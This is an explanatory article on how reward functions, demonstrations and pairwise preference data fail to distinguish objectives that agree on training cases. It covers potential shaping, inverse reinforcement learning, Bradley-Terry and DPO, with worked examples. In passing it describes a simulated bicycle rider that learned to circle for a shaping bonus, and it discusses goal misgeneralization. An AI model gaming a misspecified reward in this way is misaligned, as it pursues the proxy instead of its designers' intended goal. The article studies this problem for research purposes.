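# How reward functions and learned preference models tell apart objectives that agree on all observed cases

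## Reward functions, preference data and what it means for objectives to agree

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the outcome that designers want a system to achieve, or the outcome that the system actually pursues. Designers rarely write an objective down in full. They give the system a goal specification, which may be a rule for awarding points, a set of examples or a text, and training adjusts the system until it does well by that specification. Training and testing cover a limited range of situations. If two different objectives agree on all of them, nobody can tell from the training record alone which one the designers intended or which one the system learned. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes how two reward functions for a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, may produce identical outputs in training but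 encourage very different behaviour once conditions change.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more of them. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from six parts:

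- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to the step from state s by action a to state s′;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, by which later rewards count for less.

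"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore sums up everything relevant about the past, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

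G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. A process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy, and it has several when actions tie for the highest expected return.

The reward function is separate from the policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. During training, an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy. After training, the policy can run without rewards. We can therefore ask separately what objective the designers' reward function encodes and what objective, if any, the trained policy has.

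### A corridor with a coin

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right. A coin lies in one of the two end cells, and the episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. A state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. A level is a version of the corridor with the coin in a fixed cell. In every training level, the coin is in cell 5.

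We can define two reward functions for this task. The coin reward gives 1 for a step into the coin's cell and 0 otherwise. The right-cell reward gives 1 for a step into cell 5 and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the right gets its reward on the second step, for a return of 0.9. An agent that steps right, left, and then right twice gets it on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729.

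| Level | Course of action | Return by the coin reward | Return by the right-cell reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 5 (training) | straight right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin in cell 5 (training) | right, left, right, right | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Coin in cell 5 (training) | straight left | 0 | 0 |
| Coin in cell 1 | straight right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Coin in cell 1 | straight left | 0.9 | 0 |

The coin is in cell 5 on every training level, so the two functions assign the same reward to every step and the same return to every trajectory, and they have the same optimal policy. Longer training on these levels would never produce a reward that fits one function but not the other. When the coin is in cell 1, the two optimal policies move the agent in opposite directions.

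The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used to study the same ambiguity. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) likewise writes out the game's two reward functions as equal on the training levels and different elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard than equality of numbers, based only on optimal policies. It compares an intended reward function with a proxy, a stand-in that favours much the same behaviour in most training situations. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, and "go to the corner" is the proxy for "go to the cheese". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also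 optimal under the intended function. Otherwise the level is distinguishing, and some policy that is optimal under the proxy falls short of the best return available under the intended function. That shortfall is the policy's regret. In the corridor with the coin on the left, an agent that heads right has a regret of 0.9 under the coin reward.

The two standards can give different results, for example in a corridor with no coin. The coin reward is then always 0, so every policy is optimal under it, including heading right. If the coin reward is the intended function, this level is non-distinguishing, even though the two functions assign different numbers to the step into cell 5. If the right-cell reward is the intended function, the level is distinguishing, because an agent that heads left is optimal under the coin reward but gets nothing under the right-cell reward. A claim that two reward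 functions agree on a level should therefore specify whether they agree in their numbers or only in their optimal policies and, if only in their policies, which function is the intended one.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and preference models

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. In Rawat's example, a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Researchers therefore use reward learning, which infers a reward function from human data.

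One source of data is demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, given some assumption about how well the expert plans. Another source is pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories, or two answers that a language model gave to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, on many such choices. The model gives each output a single score, and training adjusts the model until the preferred outputs tend to score higher. Training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers one output to the other.

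The preference model then replaces the missing reward function. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. The penalty is needed because the scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those that people compared. Without it, Rawat notes, the language model can reach high scores with degenerate behaviour.

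In the corridor, neither demonstrations nor preferences from the training levels can tell the two objectives apart. An expert who wants the coin walks right, and so does one who wants to be in the right-hand cell. A judge comparing a walk to the right with a walk to the left will choose the walk to the right under either objective. If two reward functions induce the same expert behaviour, Skalse and colleagues write, "no amount of expert demonstrations can distinguish them", and they make the same point about preferences over trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the data have the same distribution under both functions, so no estimator that relies on the data alone can separate them.

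One comparison from a level with the coin on the left would distinguish this pair, but other ambiguities are harder to resolve. An expert who always acts optimally takes the same path whether the coin gives a reward of 1 or 2, so the size of the reward can't be inferred from demonstrations of optimal behaviour on any level. This is a simple case of partial identifiability, where more than one reward function remains possible even with unlimited data.

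Skalse and colleagues give a general way to describe how much a data source leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat the source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would generate. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). These groups form the invariance partition of f. A learner with unlimited data can find the right group but has no evidence for choosing within it. If f returns optimal demonstrations on the training levels, the coin reward and the right-cell reward share a group. If f also covers levels with the coin on the left, those two rewards fall into separate groups, but the coin reward still shares a group with a version that is twice as large.

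### Three grades of agreement

How far two objectives agree depends on the range of cases considered. The narrowest range is the observed cases, which are the situations, demonstrations and comparisons covered in training or testing. The coin reward and the right-cell reward agree on all of these but on few others. Preference models have the same limit because, in Rawat's account, comparisons determine differences in reward only for the kinds of output that people compared. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do after its environment changes, rather than a single prediction, because several internal models of the world can fit the same observed behaviour.

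A wider range includes every case that the system can represent. If the system's input describes two situations in the same way, it must treat them as a single case. Suppose that the agent in the corridor has a camera that registers a coin only as a round yellow object. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the round yellow object then agree on every state that the system can represent, including states that never came up in training. They disagree about a corridor with a brass button in it, but the agent cannot tell that corridor from one with a coin. This agreement is easy to check in the original corridor, which has ten states (five positions for the agent times two for the coin). A language model accepts more prompts than anyone could list, so testers can check only a sample.

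The widest range is all possible cases, whether or not the system can represent them. In a straight corridor, one reward might be for reaching the cell with no neighbour on its right, and another for reaching the cell that has every other cell on its left. These must be the same cell, whatever the corridor's length or contents. The descriptions still differ, but whether the objectives do is open to dispute. Philosophers call a standard extensional if it treats two descriptions as the same whenever they apply to exactly the same cases, and hyperintensional if it can distinguish descriptions even when they must apply to the same cases.

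### The same objective or two?

After seeing the coin in cell 1, few people would call the coin reward and the right-cell reward the same objective. The general question of what makes two objectives the same is harder, and it has four main answers.

- Two objectives are the same if they lead to the same choices in the environment at hand, a standard close to the one by which Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic when all the compatible reward functions lead to identical outcomes.
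- Two objectives are the same only if they give the same verdicts in every environment, including environments where actions have different effects from those in training.
- Objectives can differ even if their verdicts never do, because they may have different content or rest on different reasons.
- Nothing settles which of several equally good descriptions gives a system's real objective, a possibility that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises for beliefs and goals alike and that gains support from the argument of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness reflects only the fit between a formal model and a system.

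The choice among these answers affects what counts as reward misspecification, a difference between the reward function designers use and the objective they intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish this error in specification from goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists three forms of misspecification: wrong weights on the right properties, different properties in place of the intended ones, and the right properties measured over too narrow a domain. A designer who wants the agent to get the coin but rewards it for reaching the right-hand cell has substituted one property for another. If two objectives agree whenever they lead to the same choices in the training levels, the designer has made no mistake as long as the coin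 stays on the right. If they must match in every environment to agree, the reward function was wrong from the start.

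## The view that objectives are the same when they lead to the same choices

The most permissive of the four answers treats two objectives as the same whenever they lead to the same choices in a given environment. The argument for it comes from decision theory, where the numbers assigned to outcomes only represent choices. Two sets of numbers that represent the same choices therefore differ only in notation, like the same temperature written in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The claim needs more argument for reward functions, because some that look like different objectives produce the same choices.

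### Utility and its arbitrary scale

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's choices satisfy four axioms of consistency, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

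Suppose someone likes a holiday better than a book and a book better than nothing, and is indifferent between a book for certain and a one-in-four chance of the holiday and otherwise nothing. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for the book and 4 for the holiday fit these preferences. Utilities of 10, 12 and 18 fit equally well. Utilities of 0, 2 and 4 keep the order but do not fit, because they would make the book better than the gamble. In general, choices between lotteries determine utility only up to a positive affine transformation, u′ = au + b with a > 0. The person's preferences therefore determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities of outcomes, but the unit and zero point are conventions.

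An agent in a Markov decision process also chooses between lotteries, because each policy gives a probability to every trajectory. The return serves as the utility, so we can ask which changes to a reward function rescale the return or shift it by a constant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c. Many changes shift the return by a constant, because reward can move from one step to another as long as the total changes by the same amount on every trajectory. Skalse and colleagues prove that one family of changes, potential shaping, accounts for all of these shifts, apart from changes to steps that the agent can never reach. The result requires the potential, defined below, to have the same value in every starting state.

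### Potential shaping

Potential shaping began as a solution to a practical problem. When the reward in a task comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, designers often add extra rewards for signs of progress. These hints can change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recounts the case of a simulated bicycle rider that earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that do not have the following form:

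R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns each state a number, which the designer can choose freely, except that Φ must be 0 in terminal states, where the episode ends. A step to a state with higher potential generally earns a bonus, and a step back takes it away, after adjusting for discounting.

One example is a chain of three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, where it can stay or move to B. In B it can stay or move to C, which is terminal. The original function R₁ gives 1 for the step from B to C and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9. The potentials of A, B and C are 2, 5 and 0.

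| Step | R₁ | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The returns suggest that R₂ is the same objective as R₁, although the two look different when compared step by step. R₂ gives a high reward for reaching B, and the step into C, the only one that R₁ rewards, looks like a punishment.

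| Course of action from A | Return by R₁ | Return by R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to C | 0.9 | 2.5 − 3.6 = −1.1 |
| Wait one step in A, then go to C | 0.81 | −0.2 + 2.25 − 3.24 = −1.19 |
| Go to B, wait one step, then go to C | 0.81 | 2.5 − 0.45 − 3.24 = −1.19 |
| Go to B and stay there forever | 0 | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 |
| Stay in A forever | 0 | −2 |

Every return falls by exactly 2, so the ranking does not change. The shaping terms along any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

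[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is −2 for every trajectory that starts in A. This cancellation depends on the rule about terminal states. If C had a potential of −10, an agent that reached C on its second step would have an extra term of 0.81 × −10 = −8.1 in its return, so it would do better never to finish.

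The same arithmetic explains the bicycle. Suppose the agent can also step back from B to A, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step from A to B but no penalty for the step back. Circling between A and B forever then has a return of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for going straight to C. With the potentials above, the step back subtracts 3.2, so a round trip from A adds 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38 to the return. Waiting in A for two steps adds the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by circling.

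Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They also proved the converse, that any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best unless we assume more about the environment. This extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, that the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary, to tasks with many steps.

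Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues note, learning algorithms often fail to find a policy that is optimal overall. Many of these algorithms store Q-values, which are running estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The apparent preference for B in R₂ thus has the same effect as an initial estimate that B is a good state to be in. This is perhaps the best evidence for treating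 R₁ and R₂ as one objective, since a change in the learner's starting estimates can reproduce the entire difference between them.

### Matching the data to the use

If some differences between reward functions do not matter, a learner doesn't need data that reveal them. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Alongside the data source f, whose invariance partition groups the reward functions that generate the same data, they describe the intended use of the reward function as a second function, g. If the designer wants an optimal policy, g maps each reward function to its optimal policies. The data are good enough for the use if, for all R₁ and R₂,

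f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose R₁ is the true reward function and the learner settles on R₂, which fits the data equally well. If the condition holds, this mistake does not change the output the designer wanted. The condition holds when every group in f's partition lies inside a single group in g's partition. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g.

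If f returns the optimal policy in the chain, then R₁, its shaped version R₂ and a doubled version of R₁ fall into one group. The data pass the test if g is also the optimal policy, but fail if g is the loss from waiting one step in A, because that loss is 0.09 under R₁ and 0.18 under the doubled version.

Two general results follow from the definition. First, anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so later processing cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the data. Second, if two sources each reveal a difference that the other misses, combining them is strictly less ambiguous than using either alone.

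### What demonstrations leave open

Whether two objectives lead to the same demonstrations depends on how the expert chooses actions. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses three models of the expert. All three use a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

A Boltzmann-rational expert picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-entropy expert maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by 1/β. Its choice probabilities follow a similar formula, but with a "soft" Q-function that includes the later bonuses. An optimal expert takes only optimal actions, and Skalse and colleagues assume that it takes each of them with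 positive probability. Without that assumption, a reward of 0 everywhere would be consistent with any behaviour, since every action would be optimal.

The differences that these sources cannot reveal fall into a few classes. S′ is the next state, which may be random, and E is the average over its possible values.

- *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for particular next states but keeps the average immediate reward of each action in each state: E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)].
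- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step.
- An *optimality-preserving transformation* can change the reward function in any way that keeps the same actions optimal. Formally, some function Ψ of the states must satisfy E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under R₂.
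- A *general optimality-preserving transformation* satisfies the same inequality, with equality exactly when a belongs to a set O(s). In the states that the expert visits, O(s) must contain exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁. In other states it can be any non-empty set of actions.
- A *mask* changes the reward freely on a chosen set of steps and nowhere else: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) for every step outside the set.

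With these definitions, Skalse and colleagues give exact limits for unlimited data in a fixed environment.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward function that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A Q-function (of a known policy, of an optimal policy, or soft) | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from either of those experts | The same, plus a mask of the steps that the agent can never reach |
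| The policy of an optimal expert | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Trajectories from an optimal expert | General optimality-preserving transformations |

S′-redistribution can hide large differences between reward functions. Suppose a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for the red room and −2 for the blue room, and another gives the reverse. Both average 1. The two functions favour opposite outcomes, but the agent cannot influence which room it enters, so the difference never affects a choice. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for impossible steps, such as a jump from A directly to C in the chain. It no longer applies if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, because next states then have no separate rewards to redistribute. The amount of ambiguity therefore depends partly on the form in which designers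 write rewards.

Further down the table, an expert who makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much it lowers the return. In A, waiting one step lowers the return by 0.09 under R₁, so a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10 moves to B about 71% of the time. If we double the reward for reaching C, the loss rises to 0.18 and the expert moves to B about 86% of the time. A learner that knows β can infer the size of the reward from these frequencies. It can't do this with an optimal expert, who moves to B every time in both cases.

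An optimal expert shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. For example, a reward function that gives 0 for the steps from A to B and from B to C, −1000 for staying in A and −0.001 for staying in B has the same optimal policy as R₁. But it ranks other policies differently, because it makes waiting one step in A far worse than waiting a hundred steps in B, whereas R₁ makes it better. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational expert's policy therefore passes the test even if g is the complete ranking of policies. An optimal expert's policy passes if g is the set of optimal policies but fails if g is the complete ranking.

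The last row of the table is looser still, because an optimal expert never enters some parts of the environment. Suppose a door leads from A to a side room D. D might contain nothing, or it might contain a reward of 100 on the next step while going through the door gives a reward of −90. The return from going through the door would then be −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, less than the 0.9 available from C, so the expert would ignore the door in either case. The rewards inside D can be almost anything, as long as the reward for entering D keeps the return below 0.9.

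Even so, this ambiguity is harmless if the designer only wants to compute an optimal policy and run it in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that all three kinds of expert provide enough information for this, as do most other common data sources. The main exception is a form of noiseless comparison data. A learner with both Q-values and the returns of complete episodes has less ambiguity than with either alone. The Q-values reveal potential shaping, some of which the returns miss, and the returns reveal S′-redistribution among reachable steps, which the Q-values do not.

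### Other discount rules, larger state spaces and normalisation

These results assume that the expert discounts exponentially, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Much behavioural science research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + t) for a delay of t steps, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to such agents in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

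In one example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home has a reward of 0. Before joining, the agent values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising looks best. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A "resolute" agent keeps to the plan, a "naïve" agent joins and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" agent foresees the change of mind and never joins. The same reward function therefore leads to three patterns of choice, depending on how the agent handles its inconsistency.

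Skalse and Abate study naïve and sophisticated agents that choose actions with Boltzmann noise. They find that, in tasks of bounded length, these agents' behaviour determines the reward function up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. The undetectable changes to the reward function are those that shift the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, these changes have no simple formula and depend on how the environment works.

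The consequences are more serious when the reward is put to use. Suppose that a person can take a prize now or wait one step for another. Under the hyperbolic rule, a prize one step away counts for half. If the rewards are 1 now and 1 later, the person compares 1 with 0.5. If they are 5.5 now and 10 later, the person compares 5.5 with 5. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so a noisy chooser takes the early prize equally often. But a machine that pursues the person's reward with γ = 0.9 should take the early prize in the first case, since 1 is more than 0.9, and wait in the second, since 9 is more than 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment of this kind, if the person and the machine weigh the next step differently, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same human behaviour but has different optimal policies for the machine. The test f ≤ g then fails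 without any change in the environment, so "the same choices" has a definite meaning only when we specify who is choosing and with what discount rule.

A second extension goes beyond the finite sets of states and actions that Skalse and colleagues assume, since a robot arm, for example, can take a continuous range of positions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a matching result for very general state and action spaces, for maximum-entropy experts in tasks with a fixed number of steps. A learner can identify the reward function only up to potential shaping and changes to cases that have probability zero. They also show that the pure shaping changes are exactly the additions to the reward that give no action an advantage over any other, in any state and under any policy.

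Their treatment of the remaining differences comes close to formally stating the view that objectives are the same when they lead to the same choices. They group reward functions that differ only by potential shaping into classes, and prove that the classes correspond one to one with the policies they produce. Each class contains a "myopic" member, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability under the expert's policy, multiplied by the weight on the entropy bonus. If the weight is 1 and the expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their rewards are about −0.22 and −1.61. An agent with this reward function reproduces the expert's behaviour without considering later consequences, because the later rewards and entropy bonuses cancel on average. The same class may also contain a reward function that gives reward only for a distant result, and on this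 view the two are the same objective.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the myopic reward function gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount rate and the environment stay the same. An analyst can therefore estimate how much better one treatment policy is than another without finding the true reward function. The units of that difference are still set by convention, because observing behaviour is not enough to separate the scale of the reward from the amount of noise in the choices.

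When an analyst needs a single reward function, van der Laan and colleagues add a normalisation, a rule that picks one member of the class. A common rule sets the reward of a reference action to a known value in every state. In the chain, the rule could be that staying always earns 0. Changing the −0.2 for staying in A and the −0.5 for staying in B to 0 requires further shaping, with potentials of −2 in A and −5 in B. The step from A to B then earns 2.5 − 4.5 + 2 = 0, and the step from B to C earns −4 + 5 = 1. This recovers R₁, as would starting from any other shaped version of R₁ and applying the same rule.

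The rule can recover the *true* reward function if staying really is neutral for the agent, because it then adds information that the behaviour could not supply. If the analyst adopts the rule only for convenience, it selects the member of the class that is easiest to read, but gives no reason to think that R₁ rather than R₂ is the agent's objective.

### Sameness relative to a use and an environment

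An obvious objection is that two objectives can stop counting as the same when only the discount factor or the environment changes, which seems strange. R₁ and R₂ count as the same when γ is 0.9. If we keep the rewards in R₂ but run the agent with γ = 0.85, staying in B forever loses 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3, in discounted reward, while moving to C still loses 4. The agent goes to B and never leaves, although under R₁ it would still go to C. The groups also depend on the environment's transition probabilities. If the button led to the red room nine times out of ten, the two reward functions for the rooms would no longer have the same average.

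Defenders of the view can reply that this dependence is the point of the framework, because a claim that two reward functions are "the same" is incomplete until g is specified. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar point about what people want from a learned reward function. If the purpose is to imitate an expert, the inferred preferences need not match the expert's real intentions as long as they help the imitation, but a faithful match is essential if the purpose is to understand the expert's motives. The same ambiguity can therefore be harmless for imitation and serious for understanding motives, and a single verdict on whether two reward functions are the same would hide this difference.

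Potential shaping is special among the undetectable changes because it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided that the discount rate stays fixed, whereas S′-redistribution is tied to one set of probabilities. A designer who expects the environment to change can choose a more demanding g, but Skalse and colleagues show that many common data sources then fail the test. Their theorems do not cover uses that depend on more than the average return, such as avoiding rare but large losses. These uses also require a more demanding g.

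The reply is convincing when the designer can state g in advance and f models the expert correctly, which is a strong assumption when the expert is human. It helps less when the designer doesn't yet know where the system will run. In the corridor, the coin reward and the right-cell reward are one objective if g covers only the training levels, and two if g includes a level with the coin on the left. The framework gives the correct answer for each g, but the designer still has to decide which levels g should include.

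## Differences that pairwise preference data cannot show

Pairwise comparisons, like demonstrations, cannot distinguish some reward functions from each other. This would be true even if all annotators agreed and the model gave every response a different embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an input.

### The Bradley-Terry model

If r(x, y) is the score that a preference model gives to response y to a prompt x, the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is:

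P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 have the same gap, so they give the same probability. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the data. A response with a score of 102 may be the worst response to its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

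### Shifts that depend only on the prompt

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the added amount can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose that r and r′ give the same probability for every pair of responses to x. Their gaps must then be equal:

r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Rearranging gives r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y′) − r(x, y′). The two functions therefore differ by the same amount for every response to x, and this amount can depend only on the prompt:

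r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method known as DPO, treats all reward functions related in this way as one equivalence class. The paper proves that they share an optimal policy as well as their preference probabilities. In this setting, the best policy π* maximises the expected score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a reference model π_ref. The solution is

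π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every numerator by exp(f(x)/λ). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. If each response counts as a complete one-step episode, this is a case of potential shaping with a potential of −f(x) in the starting state.

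DPO uses this cancellation to do without a separate preference model. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The remaining term also belongs to the equivalence class, so the method in effect normalises the reward.

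Rawat works through an engine-replacement example in which the engine's mileage serves as the prompt and the action as the response. The weight λ is 0.5.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π* | Reward recovered from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | keep | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.968 | 0.239 |
| Low | replace | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.032 | −1.261 |
| High | keep | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.730 | 0.301 |
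| High | replace | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.270 | −0.399 |

The gap between the rewards for keeping and replacing the engine is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, in both the original and recovered rewards. But the original reward for keeping the engine is 0.8 higher at low mileage than at high mileage, while the recovered reward for keeping it is 0.06 lower.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt does no harm when a developer wants the best response to that prompt. It matters when the developer picks the highest-scoring responses across many prompts, for example to use as training data. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and the responses to another score 2 and 0. The top two are the responses that score 3 and 2, one from each prompt. If we add 5 to both scores for the second prompt, the top two both come from that prompt,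 although the ranking within each prompt hasn't changed.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much such shifts matter. They scored 1,512 responses to 378 prompts with six open reward models and kept the top 30% for each model. Human annotators had already rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This did not change any ranking within a prompt, but the responses selected with the adjusted scores had average ratings 0.07 to 0.33 points lower.

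The level of the scores for each prompt therefore contained useful information. The three models that learned from pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, which is surprising because the Bradley-Terry formula does not constrain that level. Perhaps the networks learned useful levels by generalizing from one prompt to others, but the comparisons do not guarantee this.

Human ratings can supply the level that pairwise preferences leave out. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with and without a term that ties the average score for each prompt to its average human rating. Among the models with 1.7 billion parameters, those without this term ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected had ratings 0.12 points lower. A benchmark that tests only comparisons within prompts would have given higher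 scores to the models that selected lower-rated responses.

### Three failures with segments of behaviour

In robotics and games, annotators often compare short stretches of a trajectory, called segments. Researchers usually assume that these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each segment's partial return, the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that under this assumption even unlimited comparisons of fixed-length segments can fail to identify the optimal policies, and they describe three situations in which this happens.

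Comparisons between outcomes can fail to show which action is better when annotators never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win or a loss, where the loss is worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is better. An annotator who always picks the outcome with the higher reward will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases.

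Knox and colleagues show that the same failure can occur without randomness. Suppose a direct exit gives a reward of −10, while a detour takes two steps with equal rewards. The detour has a higher total reward than the direct exit if each step gives −4, and a lower one if each gives −6. In both cases, an error-free annotator who compares single steps prefers a step of the detour to the direct exit.

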